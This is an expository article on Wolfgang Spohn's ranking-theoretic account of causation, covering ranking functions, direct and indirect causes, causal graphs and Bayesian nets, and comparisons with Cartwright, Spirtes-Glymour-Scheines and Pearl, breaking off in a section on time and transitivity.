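# Wolfgang Spohn's ranking-theoretic account of causation and its link to causal graphs

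## What makes one fact a cause of another, according to Spohn?

The ranking-theoretic account of causation is a theory of what makes one particular fact a cause of another. Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher at the University of Konstanz, has developed it since the early 1980s. He holds that a cause is a special kind of reason, a fact that makes its effect more credible given everything else that came before the effect. Spohn invented ranking functions to measure credibility. They grade disbelief in whole numbers and play the role for plain belief that probabilities play for degrees of confidence. Ranking functions also yield causal graphs, the diagrams of variables and arrows used in statistics and computer science, and Spohn has used such graphs in the theory of rational decision.

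The theory starts from a problem that David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. We can watch a stone hit a window and the window break, but we don't see a necessity that ties the second event to the first. As Hitchcock (2003) recalls in *Of Humean Bondage*, Hume counted causation among the relations that are to us "the cement of the universe", but argued that neither a priori reason nor direct observation gives us access to it.

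Spohn (2006), in *Causation*, proposes that an earlier A causes a later B if one may inductively infer B from A, and A from B. This is a modern version of Hume's idea that A causes B because our minds associate the two, so that belief in A passes some of its liveliness and firmness on to B. Hume also held that causation is nothing but regular succession and, in Spohn's reading, never quite chose between the two accounts. Spohn accepts that his own account makes causal relations relative to somebody's state of belief, and only afterwards tries to recover some objectivity. In the resulting picture, as Huber describes it in an essay review of Spohn's 2012 book *The Laws of Belief*, the world contains only facts without necessity, and causation comes from our projecting the structure of our beliefs onto them.

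Taken literally, the formula about inference counts too many things as causes. A falling barometer allows one to infer a storm but does not cause it. The formula also relies on a notion of inductive inference that Hume left rudimentary, and Spohn fixes this problem first.

### Ranks and reasons

Theories of probabilistic causation already had a measure in probability, since a cause raises the probability of its effect. In *The Structural Model and the Ranking Theoretic Approach to Causation* (2010), Spohn calls deterministic causation the primary notion, and he wanted a theory of it parallel to the probabilistic one. Spohn (2002) recalled that this study drew him from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, through Peter Gärdenfors's work on belief change, ever deeper into the theory of induction. Spohn reports in *Ranking Functions, AGM Style* that ranking functions first appeared in the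 postdoctoral thesis he submitted in 1983.

The obstacle was that plain belief has only three grades: a person holds a proposition true, holds it false, or leaves it open. A list of what she holds true does not determine what she should believe after learning something she had held false. Probabilities of 0 and 1 do not determine it either, because the usual rule for conditional probability divides by the probability of the new information, which here is zero. This gap is serious for a theory of causation because asking whether A caused B means supposing that A did not happen, while firmly believing that it did.

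Spohn begins with a frame, a finite set of variables. Each variable is tied to one case and one time. For example, the temperature in Konstanz at noon on 1 January 2004 is a variable that could have taken many values and actually took 2°C. A possible course of events gives every variable in the frame one value. A proposition is a set of such courses, and causes and effects are propositions about single variables.

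A ranking function κ gives each course of events a whole number, 0 or higher, as its degree of disbelief, and at least one course must get 0. A proposition takes the lowest rank among its courses, because one disbelieves it no more than the most plausible way for it to come true. Two further quantities follow by subtraction:

- the conditional rank of B given A: κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)
- the two-sided rank of A: τ(A) = κ(not-A) − κ(A)

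A positive τ(A) means the person believes A, a negative τ(A) means she disbelieves it, and zero means she does neither. κ(A) = 0 alone means only that she does not disbelieve A. The conditional version is τ(B | A) = κ(not-B | A) − κ(B | A).

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Reasons and Causes* (Spohn 1983) gives an example with two alarm clocks, which can be worked through with invented ranks. Suppose a sleeper gives rank 0 to both clocks ringing, 2 to only the first ringing, 1 to only the second ringing and 1 to neither ringing. Silence from the second clock then has rank 1, the smaller of 2 and 1, so she believes that it will ring, with two-sided rank 1. Given that the first clock rings, silence from the second has rank 2 − 0 = 2, and the two-sided rank of its ringing rises to 2. Given that the first clock stays silent, which has rank 1, ringing and silence of the second both have rank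 1 − 1 = 0, so she has no opinion about whether it will ring.

So the first alarm is a reason to expect the second. In general, A is a reason for B given a background S if τ(B | A and S) is greater than τ(B | not-A and S). Nobody has to believe A for this to hold. Write p for the first of these two numbers and q for the second. Because zero divides belief from disbelief, Spohn distinguishes four kinds of reason by where p and q lie:

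| Kind of reason | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additional | p > q > 0 | p = 3, q = 1 |
| Sufficient | p > 0 ≥ q | p = 2, q = 0 |
| Necessary | p ≥ 0 > q | p = 0, q = −2 |
| Weak | 0 > p > q | p = −1, q = −3 |

A reason is both sufficient and necessary when p is above zero and q is below it; no other kinds overlap. The first alarm is a sufficient reason. Spohn's example of an additional reason involves someone who expects a candidate to get a job because of her other qualities and does not know whether she speaks French. Her speaking French would still be a reason to expect her to get the job, although the person already believes she will. For a weak reason, both p and q are below zero, as when a long-shot treatment makes a recovery less incredible without making anyone expect it. The 1983 article, which did not yet use ranks, allowed only for sufficient and necessary reasons.

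### Direct causes

With these tools the definition of a direct cause is short. Let A be a fact about the variable x and B a fact about the variable y. A is a direct cause of B in a given course of events if:

1. A and B both obtain in that course of events;
2. x comes before y in time;
3. A is a reason for B given the rest of B's past, that is, given the actual values of all variables in the frame that are earlier than y and different from x.

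The cause is additional, sufficient, necessary or weak according to the kind of reason that A is under clause 3.

Spohn acknowledges that clause 2, which requires causes to precede their effects, is an assumption. He says he does not understand well why philosophers doubt it. His only argument for it is that his theory would not work at all otherwise, and he leaves open whether that speaks for temporal precedence or against the theory. The theory needs the assumption because being a reason is symmetric: if the first alarm is a reason to expect the second, the second is a reason to think that the first has rung. Ranks alone therefore do not determine which is the cause and which is the effect. Spohn also assumes that no two variables in the frame are simultaneous, which sets simultaneous causation aside.

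Clause 3 matters most, and its demand for the *whole* past seems excessive. Spohn arrived at it by asking how reasons and causes can differ. The barometer's fall is a reason to expect a storm, but it is no longer a reason once we take the earlier drop in air pressure into account, so it was only a spurious cause. A traffic light turns red and a car stops. Given that the driver braked in between, the red light makes no further difference, so it was at most an indirect cause. A cause can also fail to look like a reason at first. Someone presses a light switch, the light stays off, and she concludes that her pressing did nothing. But another person pressed a second switch for the same lamp at the same moment, and given that, her pressing did keep the lamp dark.

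Considering a further fact can reverse any of these verdicts, and considering yet another can restore it. The reversals may stop early in practice, but they are logically guaranteed to stop only when every fact before the effect has been considered. This past includes only what the frame describes, so the verdict depends on the choice of frame.

Clause 3 is also Spohn's reply to a general objection to definitions of this type. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) argued that causes raise the probability of their effects only in situations that are causally homogeneous, meaning alike in the effect's other causes. In other situations, the statistics are misleading. Cartwright opens with a letter from an insurer of college teachers, which concedes that owning its policy will not make anyone live longer, whatever the lifespans of policyholders might suggest. The circumstances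 must therefore include the effect's other causes but exclude the links between A and B, since A makes no further difference once those links are given. But sorting the facts this way requires already knowing what causes what, which makes the definition circular.

Spohn avoids this problem by defining direct causes first. The frame contains no links between a direct cause A and its effect B, so none have to be excluded from the background facts. The background can therefore include everything earlier than B except A, whether or not it is relevant to B. This covers all the other causes of B, and listing these facts requires knowing only when they occurred, not what they caused.

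Cartwright thought that holding an irrelevant factor fixed could make a real cause seem to have no effect, or make a factor with no effect seem to be a cause. In *Direct and Indirect Causes* (1990), Spohn agrees with Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober that her example does not show this. He also proves that A raises the probability of B by exactly as much given the whole past as it does given only the earlier variables that bear directly on B in at least one possible course of events, so holding the other variables fixed does no harm. The same result holds for ranks.

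Narrowing the circumstances further, to the other *actual* causes of B, is riskier because it can omit a fact that affects how much a cause contributes. Spohn imagines going into business selling red orange juice. Without competitors, his chance of getting rich is 0.9 whether he sets a high price or a low one. With competitors, it is 0.1 at the high price and 0.5 at the low one. In fact he has no competitors and charges the high price. The price then makes no difference to his success, so it is not among the causes. But it does determine how much the monopoly adds to his chance of getting rich, which is 0.8 at the high price and 0.4 at the low one.

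In 1961 the statistician I. J. Good held fixed the past of the cause instead of the past of the effect. Spohn objects with the example of a game in which two players choose independently and their choices determine the outcome. Under Good's rule, the influence of one player's choice depends on whether the other has already chosen, even though the order does not affect the game. If the outcome's past is held fixed instead, the influence does not depend on the order.

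For direct causes, the reply to Cartwright seems to me free of any hidden causal term. But it is demanding, because the believer needs conditional ranks even for combinations of facts that break the laws she accepts. The next example depends on such combinations.

### A chain and a fork

In a causal chain, A causes B and B causes C. In a fork, A causes both B and C, and B is only a symptom of C. If every link is necessary and sufficient, both structures show the same regularity, in which either all three facts occur or none does. In *Deterministic Causation*, Spohn (2000) argues that a regularity theory therefore cannot distinguish them unless it settles beforehand, case by case, whether A belongs to the circumstances in which B and C occur. Yet if A occurs and B unexpectedly does not, we expect C to fail in the chain but still to occur in the fork.

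Ranks can express this. Let A, B and C follow one another in time, and let κ(A) = κ(not-A) = 0. Spohn assigns these conditional ranks:

| | Chain, given A | Chain, given not-A | Fork, given A | Fork, given not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B and not-C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| not-B and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not-B and not-C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each number is a count of broken causal links. If A and C occur but B does not, two links in the chain are broken, because B did not follow A and C occurred without B. In the fork, the same events break only the link from A to B.

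When all three facts occur, A is a direct cause of B in both cases, because τ(B | A) = 1 and τ(B | not-A) = −1, and nothing else precedes B. The remaining question is what directly causes C.

In the chain, C's past apart from B is just A, so A stays fixed while B varies. Given A and B, C has rank 0 and not-C has rank 1, so τ(C | A and B) = 1. Given A, not-B has rank 1, the smaller of 2 and 1. Subtracting this from the two lower entries in the column leaves 1 for C and 0 for not-C, so τ(C | A and not-B) = −1. C's two-sided rank is 1 with B and −1 without it, so B is a necessary and sufficient direct cause of C.

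To test whether A is a direct cause of C in the chain, we hold B fixed. As before, τ(C | A and B) = 1. Given not-A, B has rank 1, and subtracting that rank leaves 0 for C and 1 for not-C, so τ(C | not-A and B) = 1 as well. A makes no difference to C once B is given, so it is not a direct cause of C.

The fork reverses both verdicts. With A fixed, τ(C | A and B) = 1. Given A, not-B has rank 1, and subtracting that rank leaves 0 for C and 1 for not-C, so τ(C | A and not-B) is also 1. Since the two values are equal, B is not a cause of C. With B fixed, τ(C | A and B) is still 1. Given not-A, B has rank 1, and subtracting that rank leaves 1 for C and 0 for not-C, so τ(C | not-A and B) = −1. A is therefore the necessary and sufficient direct cause of C.

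Both rankings give rank 0 to the same courses of events, those with all three facts or none, so a person with either ranking has the same plain beliefs. The rankings also match for every pair of variables taken alone. In both the fork and the chain, for example, B by itself is a reason for C, with two-sided ranks of 1 and −1. The rankings differ only in how they grade courses of events that the person disbelieves, so three grades of belief would not have been enough to distinguish them.

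Spohn's definition depends on temporal order as well as ranks. If B came before A and every rank in the chain stayed the same, the chain would become a fork, with B as the common cause of A and C.

### Indirect causes

In the chain, A causes C, but not directly. Spohn defines one fact as a cause of another if a series of facts leads from the first to the second and each fact in the series is a direct cause of the next. This definition makes causation transitive, so the causes of a cause are always causes of its effect.

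This admits far more causes than anyone would mention. Spohn attributes the difference to the pragmatics of causal talk, in which we pick out the surprising or important causes. A harder problem is that transitivity conflicts with two other intuitions. One is that each link in a causal chain makes the earlier links irrelevant to what follows. In Spohn's example, a lover gives a signal, and a fiddler and a mandolin player start playing and wake the beloved. Given only that the fiddler plays, the signal is still relevant to the waking because it also prompts the mandolin player. The other intuition is that a cause, direct or indirect, is positively relevant to its effect.

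Spohn keeps transitivity because it gives the weakest of the candidate definitions, so that whatever counts as a cause on a stricter definition also counts as one on his. He holds that when several explications of a notion are plausible, one should start from the weakest, because only that makes it possible to find out under which conditions the stronger ones also apply. This methodological argument does not show that causation is transitive, and Spohn mentions a case that seems to count against it. Each day's weather influences the next day's, but it hardly seems that the weather on a day a century ago still influences today's.

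A famous story about a desert traveller shows the drawback. One enemy poisons the water in his keg. A second enemy, unaware of the first, later drills a hole in the keg, and the traveller dies of thirst. The drilling caused the lack of water, which caused the death, so the drilling caused the death. But without the hole, the poison would have killed him at least as surely.

We can make this exact by assigning ranks, with the poisoning held fixed. The traveller's going without drink has two-sided rank 1 given the hole and −1 without it. His death has two-sided rank 1 if he goes without drink, hole or no hole; −1 if there is a hole and he finds something else to drink; and 2 if there is no hole and he drinks from the keg. Each step from hole to thirst to death then satisfies the definition of a direct cause. Drilling the hole therefore counts as a cause of the death, even though it makes the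 death less credible by lowering its two-sided rank from 2 to 1. Spohn thinks this verdict is right, since the second enemy can hardly plead that the traveller would have died anyway. But it means that the equation of causes with reasons holds for each direct step but can fail for the whole chain.

The same thing happens with probabilities when a cause also works against its effect by another route. In a numerical case from Spohn, A raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.8, and B, given A, raises that of C from 0.1 to 0.6. But A also counts directly against C, and overall C has probability 0.5 given A and 0.6 given not-A. Spohn concludes that A is both a cause and a counter-cause of C. He says the same of a well-known example in which a woman's contraceptive pill promotes her thrombosis along one causal chain and works against it along another.

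## Where do the arrows in a causal graph come from?

Spohn's definition of a direct cause applies to single facts, such as a fall in air pressure on a particular morning. Scientists more often ask which variables depend on which, whatever values they take. On Spohn's account, a variable y directly depends on an earlier variable x if, in at least one possible course of events, some fact about x is a direct cause of some fact about y. A causal graph has an arrow from x to y whenever y directly depends on x, and x is then called a parent of y.

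A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first makes a difference to the second in at least one course of events. For example, a lawn sprinkler makes no difference to whether the pavement is wet on a rainy day, but it does on a dry day, so the graph has an arrow from sprinkler to pavement.

The arrows never form a loop because they always point forward in time. This is one reason Spohn ties every variable to one case and one time. Among generic variables, which lack such a tie, high social status brings high income and high income brings high status, so status seems to cause itself. The loop disappears once we speak of a particular person's status today and her income next year.

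### The smallest sufficient set

The arrows can also be defined using conditional independence, without mentioning causes. Two variables x and y are independent given a set of other variables if, once we fix the values of that set, no information about x changes the probability of any value of y. Replacing probabilities with ranks gives the definition for ranks.

The parents of y are the smallest set of earlier variables that makes y independent of all the other earlier ones. The test for a direct cause holds fixed everything earlier than y except x, so x is a parent of y exactly when y still depends on x given the rest of y's past. Each non-parent makes no difference to y once the rest of the past is fixed, and we can then drop all the non-parents together by the laws of conditional independence. We cannot drop a parent, because if some set without x made y independent of every other earlier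 variable, y would also be independent of x given the whole rest of its past, and x would not be a parent.

Dropping all the non-parents together loses no information if no combination of values has probability zero. Otherwise, two perfectly correlated variables could each seem superfluous given the other, even though dropping both would lose information. This problem doesn't arise with ranks, because every course of events has a finite rank.

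This result contains two conditions that researchers on causal graphs usually state separately. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of all other earlier variables given its parents. Under the minimality condition, removing any arrow would break the Markov condition. A graph and a probability measure that together satisfy both conditions form a Bayesian net, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made widely known in the 1980s. Spohn had proposed the underlying definition of direct dependence in his 1976 dissertation, though without graphs.

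Spohn (2001), in *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence*, borrows Pearl's example of a pavement in Southern California. The season influences rainfall and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery.

| Variable | Parents | Required by the Markov condition | Excluded by the minimality condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | none | nothing | nothing |
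| Rain | season | nothing | rain is independent of season |
| Sprinkler | season | independence of rain, given season | sprinkler is independent of season |
| Wet | rain, sprinkler | independence of season, given rain and sprinkler | wet is independent of rain given sprinkler, or of sprinkler given rain |
| Slippery | wet | independence of season, rain and sprinkler, given wet | slippery is independent of wet |

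The Markov condition is equivalent to a rule for calculating the probability of a whole course of events from small pieces, one for each variable:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

With four seasons and two values for everything else, there are 64 possible courses of events, so an unrestricted probability measure needs 63 separate numbers. The factorised version needs only 17. The reduction is enormous in larger frames, which is why Bayesian nets became attractive for artificial intelligence.

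### Adding ranks

For ranks, the same rule holds with addition in place of multiplication:

κ(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = κ(season) + κ(rain | season) + κ(sprinkler | season) + κ(wet | rain, sprinkler) + κ(slippery | wet)

Suppose it is summer, which has rank 0. In summer, rain has rank 2 and a switched-off sprinkler has rank 1, while their opposites have rank 0. A dry pavement has rank 4 if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and a wet one has rank 4 if neither happens. If the pavement is wet, its being slippery has rank 0. The rank of summer, rain, no sprinkler and a wet, slippery pavement is then 0 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. Without the rain it is 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. So a person who finds in summer that the sprinkler is off and the pavement is wet and slippery believes that it has rained, with two-sided rank 5 − 3 = 2. If the sprinkler is on, the sums are 2 with rain and 0 without,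 so she still disbelieves that it has rained, with two-sided rank 0 − 2 = −2.

Rain and sprinkler are independent given the season, but they become dependent once someone learns the pavement is wet. This dependence does not add an arrow between them, because the test for an arrow holds fixed only what came earlier, and the pavement gets wet later.

Addition replaces multiplication because ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude of tiny probabilities. If a rank of n corresponds to a very small number raised to the power n, multiplying probabilities means adding ranks. Since the largest term dominates a sum of such probabilities, the rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its courses of events. Spohn notes that this translation turns most theorems about probability into theorems about ranks, though its finer points remain unclear. He can therefore apply the theory of Bayesian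 nets to deterministic causation.

### The dispute with Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who turned causal graphs into a statistical method in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, accept the same two conditions but disagree with Spohn about their status. They leave causation undefined, much as statisticians develop probability theory without first defining probability, and assume as an axiom that causal graphs are Bayesian nets. Spohn instead takes this claim to define causal dependence.

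They first defend the axiom by proving that the Markov condition holds in systems that look chancy but become deterministic once we add the missing variables, provided the outside influences on these systems are independent of one another. Their other defence is experience with systems that people can run repeatedly and test. Spohn finds neither defence sufficient. He thinks the proof shifts the question to deterministic causation, where all the old problems return, and the experience shows mainly that scientists are good at choosing which parts of the world to model.

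Spohn is more interested in how the three deal with apparent counterexamples. Whenever someone presents a causal graph that is not a Bayesian net, they find additional variables that turn it into one. Spohn finds the repairs convincing in the cases they discuss, and he asks why this strategy should keep working. He considers it incredible that we have an independent notion of causation and simply happen to find, in case after case, that the refined graph is a Bayesian net. He looked for an independent notion that would explain this and found none. For example, mechanisms seem to him to be just causal chains described in more detail, and energy transfer is irrelevant in the social sciences. He concludes that refined Bayesian nets are what we mean by causal dependence. On his view, we cannot regard one variable as depending on another unless a sequence of arrows connects them in a suitably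 refined net and continues to do so under further refinement.

This is an inference to the best explanation, but a rival explanation is that researchers may use the Markov condition as a search rule, adding variables until a graph satisfies it and then stopping. The record of successful repairs would then reflect how they search, not what "cause" means. Spohn could reply that a rule nobody would ever give up is hard to distinguish from part of the meaning. But people do seem prepared to give it up for entangled quantum particles, whose correlations resist this kind of repair. Spohn acknowledges the exception and says he would rather be silent on it.

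Spohn also qualifies his paper's title in two ways. First, Bayesian nets are not quite all there is to causal dependence, because time and space add something to the notion. Second, his thesis is about what we could ever find out, not about metaphysics. He compares it to Hilary Putnam's claim that an ideal theory, one that accounts for all possible evidence, cannot be false. The world could have been different from what such a theory describes, but it cannot *turn out* to be different, because no evidence is left to show it. In the same sense, Spohn holds, causal dependence cannot turn out to differ from the arrows in the final, complete Bayesian net.

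### Relative to what?

The appeal to a complete net is Spohn's way of removing two relativities from his definition.

First, dependence is relative to a frame. Everyone accepts that adding intermediate steps can make a direct dependence indirect, but under Spohn's definition, enlarging the frame can also make a dependence disappear. For example, the storm depends on the barometer only in a frame that omits the air pressure.

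The other relativity is to a state of belief, since independence always holds relative to particular probabilities or ranks, and these have to come from somewhere. Spohn considers objective chances and rejects them for three reasons. We often talk about causes in economics and medicine, but it is doubtful whether there are any genuine chances there. If an event is chancy, it seems more accurate to say that something caused its chance than that something caused the event. Most importantly, chance is a kind of partial determination, so it is one of the notions a theory of causation ought to explain. This leaves subjective probabilities, so the definition describes how a person conceives of causal dependence.

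To avoid both relativities, Spohn appeals to a universal frame that contains every variable needed to describe the world completely, and to subjective probabilities informed by all the facts. He takes this notion of objectivity from Richard Jeffrey. He admits that the frame and the probabilities are speculative and ill-defined, and he leaves open whether such probabilities would be unique.

Another difficulty with the appeal to full information is that someone who knew every fact would give each of them probability 1, and then no fact could raise the probability of another. In a later essay, Spohn observes that there is more to know about a fact than its objective probability, namely the fact itself, and advises against calling subjective probabilities true or false. So the proposal needs a limit on what the fully informed believer may know, and the 2001 paper does not set one.

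However, even those who leave causation undefined have difficulty avoiding the universal frame. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines apply their conditions to a frame only if it contains every common cause of any two of its variables. Spohn remarks that this, taken literally, would require every frame to include the Big Bang. Whether a frame meets the requirement also depends on variables outside it.

### Dropping a variable

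Nobody can inspect the universal frame, but one can study how causal graphs change between smaller and larger frames. Going from small to large gives few definite answers, because one can extend the probabilities to new variables in many ways. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, therefore starts with a large graph, removes one variable and asks which arrows connect the rest. The resulting graph is the reduction of the original. All arrows between the remaining variables stay, and new ones can appear in three ways.

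Leaving a variable out of the frame can remove an intermediate step from the causal graph. Suppose falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, and the low reading keeps a fisherman in port. If we leave out the barometer, an arrow leads directly from the air pressure to the fisherman's decision. This is harmless, since the decision does depend on the pressure.

Omitting a common cause from the frame is worse. The earlier ranks for a fork can illustrate this, with A as the fall in pressure, B as the barometer's fall and C as the storm. B by itself was a necessary and sufficient reason for C, so if the frame leaves out the pressure, the barometer's fall counts as a necessary and sufficient direct cause of the storm.

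The strangest new arrow starts from a neighbour of the removed common cause. Suppose someone may have rigged the barometer beforehand so that it falls whatever the air pressure does. The barometer then has two parents, the rigging and the air pressure. Assume that the pressure falling and the pressure not falling are equally plausible. An untouched barometer follows the pressure and a rigged one falls, and exceptions to either rule have rank 2. A storm comes if and only if the pressure falls, and exceptions to this rule have rank 1.

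If the frame omits the pressure, leaving the barometer alone is a sufficient direct cause of the storm. When the barometer falls and nobody has rigged it, the pressure has presumably fallen too, so a storm has two-sided rank 1. If somebody has rigged it, the fall is no evidence about the pressure, and a storm has two-sided rank 0. Such an arrow appears only if the barometer reading comes before the storm, because the test holds the reading fixed only in that case.

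Spohn proves that the reduced graph contains every arrow that the smaller frame can have. It contains exactly the right arrows if the original probabilities are faithful to the original graph, meaning that they contain no independencies beyond those that the graph's structure implies. The graph implies that two variables are independent given the fixed variables if every path between them is blocked. A path may follow arrows in either direction. It is blocked if a fixed variable lies in the middle of a chain or a fork. It is also blocked if two arrows on it meet head to head, unless we fix the variable at which they meet or one of its effects.

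Faithfulness fails when influences happen to cancel. If the contraceptive pill's direct effect on thrombosis exactly balanced its opposite effect through preventing pregnancy, dropping pregnancy from the frame would remove the arrow from pill to thrombosis, even though thrombosis depends on the pill in the larger frame. Almost all probability measures that fit a given graph are faithful to it, so Spohn treats such cases as exceptions. Arrows like the one from the rigging to the storm are rare for a similar reason. The rigging alone is no evidence about the storm and becomes relevant only once the barometer reading is fixed, so the probabilities in the smaller frame are not faithful to the smaller graph.

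The theorem also limits what the larger graph can look like, given the smaller one. If faithfulness holds, variables with no arrow between them in the small graph have none in the larger one either. An arrow in the small graph may remain in the larger one, or be replaced by a chain or a common cause, and occasionally it may come from a neighbour of a common cause. Spohn (2019) gives a rough summary in *Reply to Jim Woodward's Comments on Wolfgang Spohn's Laws of Belief*: if a variable depends on an earlier one in the smaller frame, then in the larger frame it either depends on the earlier one or shares a causal predecessor with it. He suggests this as a model for how dependence within a frame relates to causation as such.

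That reply was to the philosopher James Woodward, whose *On Wolfgang Spohn's Laws of Belief* (2019) lists relativity to a frame among his main differences with Spohn. Spohn takes the objection to be that a frame-relative account seems to deal only with conditional dependence and not with causation. He accepts that we mean something absolute when we speak of causes, and that his proposal does not make absolute causation any easier to discover. The theorem leaves open whether a given arrow reflects a real influence or a missing common cause, and Spohn has proved it only for variables, not for facts.

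### Cartwright's reply

Nancy Cartwright replied to Spohn's thesis in *What Is Wrong With Bayes Nets?* (2001), arguing that probability is a much less reliable guide to causation than the theory of Bayesian nets assumes. Two quantities can be correlated because both happen to rise over time, or because the statistics mix different populations. Conversely, a cause that both promotes and inhibits its effect may not be correlated with it.

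Spohn's definition handles the last of these cases as long as the frame contains the intermediate variables, because it tests for a direct influence with those variables fixed. Trends and mixed populations produce correlations between generic variables, whereas Spohn's theory is about single cases. In his reply to Woodward, he says that this difference put him at cross-purposes with most writers on probabilistic causation, including Cartwright in 1979. But the difference only partly protects him, because a person who knows nothing about a case except the statistics will probably carry their correlations over into her degrees of belief.

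Causes that operate by chance are a more serious threat. In Cartwright's example, a factory's process yields a chemical with probability 0.8, and it yields a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. If the two products were independent given that the process is running, they would occur together with probability 0.64, but they do so with probability 0.8. They remain correlated given their common cause, so the graph with arrows only from the process to its two products violates the Markov condition. If the pollutant appears slightly later than the chemical, Spohn's definition adds an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant, although the chemical does not produce the pollutant.

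Philosophers call such a structure an interactive fork. Spohn conceded in 2001 that if interactive forks were a normal phenomenon and not a strange exception, "my title thesis would simply be wrong". In his 2006 article he added that his framework cannot represent them in the intended sense.

The usual repair is to add a variable for whether the decisive reaction takes place on a given occasion. Once its value is fixed, the chemical and the pollutant are no longer correlated. This is plausible for a real factory, but Cartwright's case requires the process to be chancy until it yields its products, so that no earlier event determines whether both will appear. Anyone who insists that there must be such an event is relying on the Markov condition, which is the point in dispute.

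Spohn said he would give up his thesis if interactive forks proved common outside quantum physics, and Cartwright's example does not show that they are. The example is a stronger objection to his claim that Bayesian nets capture what we mean by causal dependence. We can understand the factory story, including the statement that the chemical does not cause the pollutant, without first supposing a hidden reaction that would make the graph a Bayesian net.

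## How does the account differ from Pearl's causal models?

Judea Pearl, like Spohn, wanted a theory of deterministic causation to underpin the probabilistic one, but he built his from equations. A structural model consists of a frame of variables and a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable as a function of others. Pearl calls a variable with an equation endogenous and a variable without one exogenous. Once we fix the values of the exogenous variables, the equations determine the rest. We get a causal graph by drawing an arrow to each endogenous variable from every other variable in its equation, provided that no variable depends on itself through other variables.

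In *Structural Equations and Beyond*, Huber (2013) discusses a small model of a forest fire. Lightning may strike, and an arsonist may drop a lit match. According to the model's only equation, the forest burns if at least one of these things happens. To model an intervention on the fire, such as soaking the forest, we delete this equation, set the fire to "no", and leave everything else as it was.

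In 2005 Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern used interventions to define an *actual* cause, a particular fact that caused another. In words, A is an actual cause of B if:

1. A and B both obtain.
2. We can set some of the other variables, possibly to values they did not have, so that (a) changing A as well would make B false, but (b) B stays true if A stays as it was. Clause (b) must hold even if we make only some of these other changes and hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values.
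3. A contains no superfluous part.

Suppose that lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match. The forest would still burn without the match, so we can't identify the match as a cause simply by comparing what happens with and without it. Condition 2 lets us suppose that there was no lightning. The fire then depends on the match, so the match counts as an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so does the lightning. Clause (b) prevents us from attributing to the match a change that we produced by removing the lightning.

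Halpern later revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The new version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, which makes clause (b) unnecessary. Lightning did strike, so removing the match alone no longer prevents the fire. The cause is now the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of it. Halpern proves that the new definition is stricter than its predecessors, but he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

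Spohn compared Pearl's theory with his own in 2010, in a volume honouring Pearl. The two theories agree closely when probabilities are added. If we give the exogenous variables of a structural model independent probabilities, the equations extend them to all the variables, and the result is a Bayesian net. Replacing ranks with probabilities in Spohn's theory also gives a Bayesian net. The remaining differences between the probabilistic versions look technical, but Spohn thinks that comparing the deterministic theories reveals disagreements that the shared mathematics had hidden, and he lists fifteen of them.

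### Interventions as conditioning

Pearl tests for a cause by intervening on a variable, while Spohn conditions on it, taking one of its values as given. Most researchers on causal models regard these as quite different operations, because they can give different answers. In the fork from the first section, let A be the fall in air pressure, B the barometer's fall and C the storm. The storm has two-sided rank 1 given that the barometer falls and −1 given that it does not, so someone who conditions on a steady barometer expects no storm. But holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. A structural model gives the right answer, because deleting the barometer's equation does not change the storm's equation, in which the storm depends only on the pressure.

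Spohn agrees that conditioning on the barometer alone misleads. An intervention changes a variable but leaves its past as it was, so he equates it with conditioning on the new value *together with* the actual values of all earlier variables. Given that the pressure has fallen, the storm has two-sided rank 1 whether or not the barometer falls, so holding the needle in place does not change the storm's rank. For two interventions, we apply the same method in temporal order and also hold fixed whatever happens between them as a result of the first.

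Spohn argues that most interventions in causal theory are suppositions, just as conditioning is. For example, we suppose that the moon is moved and work out what would happen to the tides, but nobody actually moves it. This is his reply to the objection that intervening is a real activity while conditioning is only a supposition. Ranks also have a technical advantage, because they let us condition on a barometer staying steady while the pressure falls, even though this breaks a law.

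Spohn admits a gap in this argument. His recipe holds fixed only the part of the past that the frame represents. If the frame contains just the barometer and the storm, it has nothing earlier to hold fixed, and conditioning on a steady barometer again leads us to disbelieve that a storm will come. Physically holding the needle steady would not change the air pressure, whether or not the model included it. Pearl presumably means interventions of this kind, which do not depend on the frame, and conditioning within a frame does not reproduce them.

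In his 2019 reply to James Woodward, who defines causes through interventions, Spohn points out that the absolute sense makes interventions harder to verify than they seem. Woodward requires that whatever does the intervening be uncorrelated with every cause of the effect that works by another route, including causes outside the model. Nobody can check this for variables that nobody has thought of. Randomised trials aim to average out such influences, and Spohn counts them among the best methods available, though he doubts that the people in a trial are necessarily representative of other populations. The difficulty of verifying interventions doesn't remove the difference between intervening on a variable and conditioning on it.

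### Time, transitivity, reduction and objectivity

Spohn builds temporal order into his definition of causation. Pearl leaves time out of his because he thinks it does too little to explain causation, and he is somewhat sympathetic to explaining the direction of time through causation instead. Spohn traces the disagreement to the kinds of variables they use. Statistical data concern generic variables, which have no position in time. Variables tied to a single case are ordered in time. The dependencies among them often fit several causal graphs, and adding the temporal order singles out one.

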